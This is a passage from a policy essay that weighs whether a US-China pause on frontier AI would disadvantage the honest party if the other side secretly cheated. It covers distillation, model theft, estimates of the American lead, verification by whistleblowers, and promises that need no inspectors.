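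Training one model across distant sites is harder than spreading out experiments. DeepMind researchers reduced the bandwidth it needs and tested their method on models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters, according to Import AI's *DeepMind makes distributed training better* (2025). Meituan's claimed model is 250 times larger than the largest of those. The tests are almost two years old, and somebody may have done better since, perhaps without publishing.

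Better algorithms would also let a small site do more. Researchers can test many ideas on small models with little computing power, but the benefits of the most important ideas may not be visible at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier-sized ones. On those figures, progress visible at small scale is about 44 per cent as fast, measured on a logarithmic scale.

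Theft would save more time than either. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report, circulated in the White House, which warned that spies could steal models from the best American data centres, probably including some still under construction. If China stole a frontier model, it would not need the 41 months of catching up in the example.

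A stolen model is also worth more during a pause. In an open race it falls behind within months, as its owner releases something better. If the owner has stopped development, the stolen model stays at the frontier indefinitely, and the thief can use it to help with secret research. The thief still needs chips to run and improve the model, so theft changes where a hidden programme starts more than how fast it advances afterwards.

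### Learning from the rival's frontier

Congressman Greg Casar argues that an American pause would slow China as well. "Chinese models currently get trained on American models," he said at an event in September, MeriTalk reported. At the same event, Representative Brett Guthrie called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow. Guthrie was addressing whether China would choose to stop, while Casar was arguing that China would slow down even if it chose not to.

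Casar is referring to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers from American models, and also use those models as tools in their own research. It quotes a Chinese state-owned outlet that calls distillation a "back door" the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who calls it a shortcut that saves them from building their own sources of data. Anthropic sells these models and wants the US government to act against distillation, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

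The gap between American and Chinese models does not show how much Chinese developers depend on copying. Anthropic puts the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, many of which are openly released. One would expect a steady gap of that size whether Chinese developers mainly copied or were capable researchers with fewer chips. Anthropic itself says that they have world-class talent and that limited computing power holds them back. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would roughly double without American laboratories to follow, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

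A pause would therefore take time to slow China down. American companies would presumably go on selling access to their existing models, and a Chinese developer could keep learning from those models until it had nearly matched them. Casar's effect would start to matter only then, because the developer would have nothing better to copy. A hidden Chinese programme could catch up fairly easily but would find it much harder to pull ahead. Collecting answers through fake accounts would also leave records with American companies, and those records could expose a secret programme.

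The effect does not protect China from American cheating. A secret American programme would start with the best models and the people who built them, so it would not need to learn from foreign models.

### Which limits a hidden programme could defeat

A hidden site could break a low limit on training almost at once. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would forbid training runs above a fixed number of operations, from 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft to 10²⁷ in the most permissive. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a hidden site used its chips at 40 per cent of that speed, it would reach the limits in these times:

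| Limit on one training run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9 or 10 months |

A cheater who breaks a low limit may still be far from the frontier, since developers passed 10²⁵ operations years ago. The violation would matter if the agreement had set the limit low because better algorithms had made small training runs dangerous.

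A cap on chips withstands cheating better, at least for a while. In the illustrative case, which uses the middle estimate, a Chinese programme that cheated throughout a two-year pause would make less than four months' progress and still be behind at the end. At the highest pace in the table, 49 per cent, it would make almost 12 months' progress and finish about five months ahead.

Over a longer period, the danger to a chip cap comes from better algorithms, especially if the agreement doesn't restrict research on them. If training efficiency triples each year, 55,000 H100-equivalents could do after 2.7 years what takes 1.1 million today. At the slower rate found for small models, this would take more than seven years. If open research also stopped and the hidden programme had to make the same improvements itself at 16 per cent of the faster rate, it would need about 17 years.

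Limits on research and self-improvement are the easiest to evade, because a cheater may not need to train anything. *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* points out that a developer can make an existing model more powerful by giving it better tools and instructions, and can split a forbidden task into parts that each look permitted. The essay concludes that states should dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, so that a violator would need years to rebuild it. That would cut off the supply of new chips, but a cheater that had already hidden 55,000 chips could keep using them until they wore out.

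## Whether signing handicaps the honest party

People who call an AI agreement worthless may mean that it would not change the rival's behavior, that it would change that behavior less than its terms require, or that it would leave the honest party worse off than having no agreement. Only the third claim, which is premise 5, is a reason to refuse to sign.

An agreement that doesn't change the rival's conduct does no harm to the honest party if that party would have held back anyway, as the United States did with germ weapons in 1969. But a rival that has to hide its work has usually changed its conduct. A hidden Chinese programme running at 16 per cent of its open pace, the illustrative figure, would make about two months' progress in a year, so the agreement would still prevent about ten months of progress. A limit on algorithmic research is more likely to leave the rival's conduct unchanged,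 because a state could secretly continue that research at close to full speed.

To show that signing leaves the honest party worse off, a critic has to compare the agreement with the open race that would happen without it.

### How large the American lead is

The honest party's main protection against a secret programme is its lead. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months in November 2026 and American computing capacity at about seven times China's. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates a lead of up to nine months and attributes it partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

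People also cite a shorter gap of four months, which often comes from comparing open and closed models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by four months on average. Many open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison is not between countries.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index conflicts with all of these estimates. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the Index says that the gap has "effectively closed", the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Epoch's index does not show the lead changing hands. Part of the disagreement is about units, since a small difference in score can still take months to make up.

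Even the number of months by which Chinese models lag American ones depends on the method, because companies release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese model released in August scores higher than an American model from January and lower than one from May. The lag is seven months if measured from the January model and three if measured from the May model. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines through each country's results and compare those.

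Leading on such an index also does not mean leading in everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. Losing a few months on the index would matter militarily only if it let one side do something the other could not counter.

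### How long the lead would last

If the United States stopped frontier work completely and China continued in secret, the months until China caught up would equal the US lead in months divided by China's hidden pace. A four-month lead would last 25 months at a hidden pace of 16 per cent and five months at 80 per cent.

| American lead | Hidden pace 16% | Hidden pace 49% | Hidden pace 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
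| 4 months | 25 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | 44 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | 56 months | 18 months | 11 months |
| 12 months | 75 months | 24 months | 15 months |

The 80 per cent column is well above 49 per cent, the most favourable case for a cheater under a cap on chips. It fits an agreement that leaves large data centres running and is meant to forbid only some of the work inside them.

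The 12-month row comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. That estimate is for a China working openly. A hidden programme could still copy existing American models, so the row may slightly overstate the honest party's position.

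If AI systems are speeding up research when the agreement begins, a four-month lead also represents a larger difference in ability than it did in 2024.

### The same rival without an agreement

Suppose AI becomes dangerous after another 12 months of progress at the normal American pace, and China starts four months behind. The next table shows when each country would reach that point. In the middle two rows, the United States discovers the cheating after ten months and both countries return to full speed at once.

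| What happens | United States arrives | China arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Open race | Month 12 | Month 16 |
| China cheats at 16%, discovered in month 10 | Month 22 | Month 24 |
| China cheats at 80%, discovered in month 10 | Month 22 | Month 18 |
| China cheats at 16%, never discovered | Never | Month 100 |
| China cheats at 80%, never discovered | Never | Month 20 |

If China cheats slowly, the United States loses less than half its lead, and everyone gains ten months to prepare. With faster cheating, China overtakes the United States before being discovered and reaches dangerous AI first. Even then, dangerous AI arrives later than it would have in a race, so whether the honest party is worse off depends on whether it cares more about who gets there first or how well prepared they are.

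Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes that another year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. A four-month lead would cover the year or two Amodei describes against a rival at 16 per cent. But if Lifland is right, no plausible American lead is long enough, and the United States would need an agreement it could check.

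The table uses the earlier payoffs (10 for winning the race, 90 for the harm of a catastrophe) to show how much the safety work matters. It assumes the worst about Beijing, that it is certain to cheat and wins if nobody discovers the cheating in time. Timely discovery restarts an even race, but at a lower risk of catastrophe because researchers have used the pause for safety work. The last column gives the chance of timely discovery above which the United States does better by signing than by racing.

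| Risk of catastrophe in an open race | Risk after the restart | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.75% | 89% |
| 20% | 15% | 64% |
| 75% | 40% | 7% |

The first two rows assume, arbitrarily, that the work cuts the risk by a quarter. The figures in the last row come from an example by the AI Futures Project. It used them to show what slower development in the United States alone might achieve, and says it is highly uncertain about them. If researchers learned nothing from the pause, signing with a party that was certain to cheat would not be worthwhile, however likely the cheating was to be discovered, and premise 5 would be true.

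Racing also carries risks that the table leaves out. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Theft could also wipe out the lead that a race preserves, and the AI Futures Project warns that China might get superhuman AI soon after the United States built it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could be further ahead when its lead matters most.

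If China ignores an agreement, at worst the United States pauses alone. Some people who distrust Beijing would accept a limited pause of that kind. Bauschard reports that Amodei says democracies can safely slow down only by up to the length of their lead. Someone who holds that view has no reason to fear an agreement that lasts no longer than that lead, because Chinese cheating would leave the United States about where they were already willing to put it.

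In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as an objection to stopping without China and wishes Amodei would say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The request is fair, because the fear of an authoritarian victory is an objection only to a pause that China ignores.

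### Whether the honest party could restart

The comparison assumes that the United States can return to full speed as soon as it discovers the cheating. Hawks doubt this. They expect that researchers who are forbidden to do frontier work will find other jobs, investors will stop paying for data centres with no purpose, and the officials who signed the agreement will not want to admit that they were fooled.

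The first two worries can change the result. In the example where China cheats at 16 per cent and is discovered in month 10, the United States has 2.4 months of its lead left. If it could work at only half speed for the first six months after restarting, it would lose three months and China would arrive first. China's open companies would have the same trouble restarting, but the staff of its secret programme would never have stopped working.

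Some researchers might leave the country altogether. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints questions from Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Ball asks whether a US-China pause would require capital controls to stop American investors from funding laboratories elsewhere, and whether Washington would have to revoke researchers' passports. He notes that such measures are common in autocracies. China could therefore keep its researchers and money more easily than the United States could, even if both governments honored the agreement. He also asks who would decide that the conditions for ending the pause had been met, and what would happen if only one party thought so.

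How fast a country can restart depends on what the agreement stops. A ban that closes laboratories and scraps chips would do the damage hawks describe. The AI Futures Project suggests a gentler pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve outside customers. They would keep their revenue, their data centres and many of their engineers, and could continue making existing models cheaper to run. For a longer slowdown, it proposes 70 per cent of computing for customers, 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish, and 5 per cent for improving capabilities. It designed these rules for the United States alone but recommends broadly similar ones for an international deal. But a rival that keeps its industry intact can also break out of the agreement faster.

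A government's reluctance to admit that it has been deceived is harder to fix. Britain knew in 1936 that the Italian cruiser Gorizia was overweight and let the matter pass, and democratic politicians used the hope of further naval treaties as an excuse to put off rearming. Six months of delay after the first good evidence would shorten the lead by about one month if the rival's hidden pace were 16 per cent, and by almost five months if it were 80 per cent.

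Negotiators could reduce this problem by making the agreement lapse every six months or so unless both governments renewed it. A president who had grown suspicious could then let it expire without having to accuse the other government of cheating or prove it. But a president who had presented the agreement as his great achievement might renew it despite his suspicions.

### Whether democracies are worse at cheating

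Dossier's complaint that an agreement would slow only the United States assumes that Washington would comply, or at least that it could not get away with cheating. This assumption has some merit, because a secret American programme would need money from Congress and probably help from private companies, whose employees can talk to reporters. Lawsuits can also expose what companies wanted to keep private, as when Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made years of the founders' emails public.

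American AI staff may be especially hard to keep quiet. Many of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and the leading executives called for a slower pace in September after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and issued a warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers, backed by legal protection for them and harsh penalties for violators, might be enough to check how American companies use their chips. It expects checking on governments to take much more.

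Small differences in people's willingness to talk can greatly change the chance that a large secret programme is exposed. Suppose 1,000 people know about a project, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of exposing it. The chance of exposure is then 63 per cent within a year and 95 per cent within three. If fear of the police cuts each person's chance to 0.01 per cent, those chances fall to about 10 and 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a critic might expect American cheating to be exposed and Chinese cheating to stay hidden.

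The difference shrinks as the number of insiders falls. With 100 people, the chance of exposure within a year is about 10 per cent in the open country and 1 per cent in the closed one, so either government could probably keep its programme secret for that year. If AI systems take over much of the research, a secret American programme might need no more than 100 people.

American agencies have also kept large secrets. The National Security Agency began collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans in 2001. USA Today reported on the programme in 2006, but the public had no proof of its scale until Edward Snowden released documents in 2013. Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about it, and a special court approved it in secret from 2006, but neither Congress nor the courts exposed it. Three months before Snowden's disclosures, the director of national intelligence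 told a Senate committee that the agency did not knowingly collect such data.

The spending would not be conspicuous either. The requested budget for American intelligence in 2013 was $52.6 billion, according to another document from Snowden. At about $4.3 billion, 55,000 H100-equivalents would cost about 8 per cent of that.

American companies could cheat even more quietly. mtslive's *America First* argues that if Chinese developers depend on copying, the United States could slow them down by delaying the public release of new abilities, with little effect on its own internal progress. The essay calls this speculation and proposes it as an alternative to a treaty. Under a treaty that limited development, the same conduct would be cheating, and Chinese observers would see only that American companies had stopped releasing better models.

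Secrets leak from China too. In 2019 someone inside the Chinese political system gave The New York Times more than 400 pages of internal papers about the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. In 2024 files from I-Soon, a contractor that hacks foreign governments for Chinese agencies, appeared on a public website. So the asymmetry is probably real but smaller than critics assume, at least for programmes run by intelligence agencies.

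Openness also helps the honest party. A government that is trying to comply has to convince its rival that it is, and a free press, hostile legislators and talkative engineers make an American promise easier to believe. If Beijing would cheat mainly out of fear, a more believable American promise makes Chinese cheating less likely.

### Unequal terms are a different complaint

Critics sometimes treat evidence that an agreement was a bad bargain as evidence of cheating. Dossier does this with the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Its main complaint is that China promised much less than the United States, which pledged to cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from the 2005 level by 2025. Everyone knew these terms, so inspections could not have improved them.

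Dossier adds that China did nothing to achieve its objectives, which is false. In 2020, China set a target for wind and solar capacity in 2030, and it reached that target in 2024. Even if the charge were true, other countries could have seen the failure as it happened.

Paris also shows how little an unequal agreement can burden a country that is free to leave. Each government chose its own target, and the treaty has no penalty for missing one. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

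The simplest terms for an AI agreement would favour the United States. If both countries froze their computing capacity at today's level, Wang's estimate implies that China would stay at about a seventh of the American total. Beijing would then have a complaint like Dossier's. To get China to sign, Washington might have to let it keep building for a while. If China doubled its capacity while the United States stood still, the American advantage would fall from sevenfold to 3.5-fold, even if neither side cheated.

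The honest party could thus end up worse off even if nobody breaks the agreement. An American who thinks so should argue about the numbers in the text, since better verification would not fix an unfair ratio. A fairer ratio would still not stop a secret programme.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a related tension in Amodei's plan, which asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead through chip controls. A wider lead better protects the honest party if the other side cheats. But Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a country far behind has more reason to race while the leader pauses, unless its fear of a catastrophe grows. The essay criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI accidents with Beijing. Sharing that information might increase that fear.

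### Promises that do not need inspectors

A government can accept a promise it cannot check if it would behave the same way without the promise, would lose little if the other side broke it, or could leave the agreement quickly. The Los Angeles Times summarises Amodei's four steps of possible agreements with China, ordered from easiest to hardest. The last column of the table applies these tests to each step.

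| Agreement | What an honest United States could lose if China cheated | Worth signing without verification? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Almost nothing, since it does not want to use AI that way | Yes |
| Testing models for cyber and biological risks before release | Some weeks' delay for each model | Probably |
| A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself | Several months of its lead | Only if it would accept the limit anyway |
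| Full pacing or a pause | Its whole lead, given enough time | Only for a short period |

China could secretly break the ban on dangerous uses, just as the Soviet Union secretly broke the germ-weapons convention. But the United States would be no safer if it kept the right to design germ weapons with AI.

Amodei says that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compares this to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side with its deterrent. The comparison works if both countries slow down, but a country that slows down alone could lose more advantage than Amodei suggests.

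Amodei has since proposed an American law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Lifland and his colleagues project that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months, though they call both figures highly uncertain. If China ignored the limit and lost no time, an American lead of seven months would shrink to five by the first milestone and to between two and 3.5 by the second; a lead of four months might disappear by then.

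But Amodei wants Congress to impose this waiting period whether or not China does the same, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If the United States is going to wait anyway, a Chinese promise to wait too leaves it no worse off, even if Beijing breaks that promise. The danger would come later if American officials trusted the promise and kept the limit longer than they otherwise would.

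Talking handicaps the honest party even less. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification methods. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by the institute's researchers Fist and Khan and their colleagues, says that any such step should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious countries. It also calls for a longer American lead, to allow time for managing risks and to give Washington more to bargain with. The Center for American Progress argued before the September summit that nobody should expect a treaty from the talks, but that it would be foolish not to find out whether China would discuss pacing.

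#### The understanding on military decisions

The two governments have already made one such promise, the unwritten Shenzhen understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had similarly agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Both armed forces have reasons to keep the promise even if nobody is watching, because generals do not want software to start a war by mistake or take away their authority. But they also have a reason to break it, because speed can win battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He supports clear limits, and fears that without them commanders under pressure will come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

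That could happen without anyone deciding to cheat. An officer who approves every target a system suggests, with a few seconds for each, has technically kept a human involved. Nobody outside the command post could tell how carefully he had considered each target, and after the battle he might not be sure himself.

The United States gives up little by making this promise. If it learned that Chinese forces had handed decisions to machines, it could change its own procedures without rebuilding an industry, although a surprise in the first hours of a war could still do harm. The understanding therefore meets the tests for an unverified promise about as well as the ban on dangerous uses does. It is very weak evidence about whether either government would keep a pause on frontier AI, where the honest party would give up something it badly wants.
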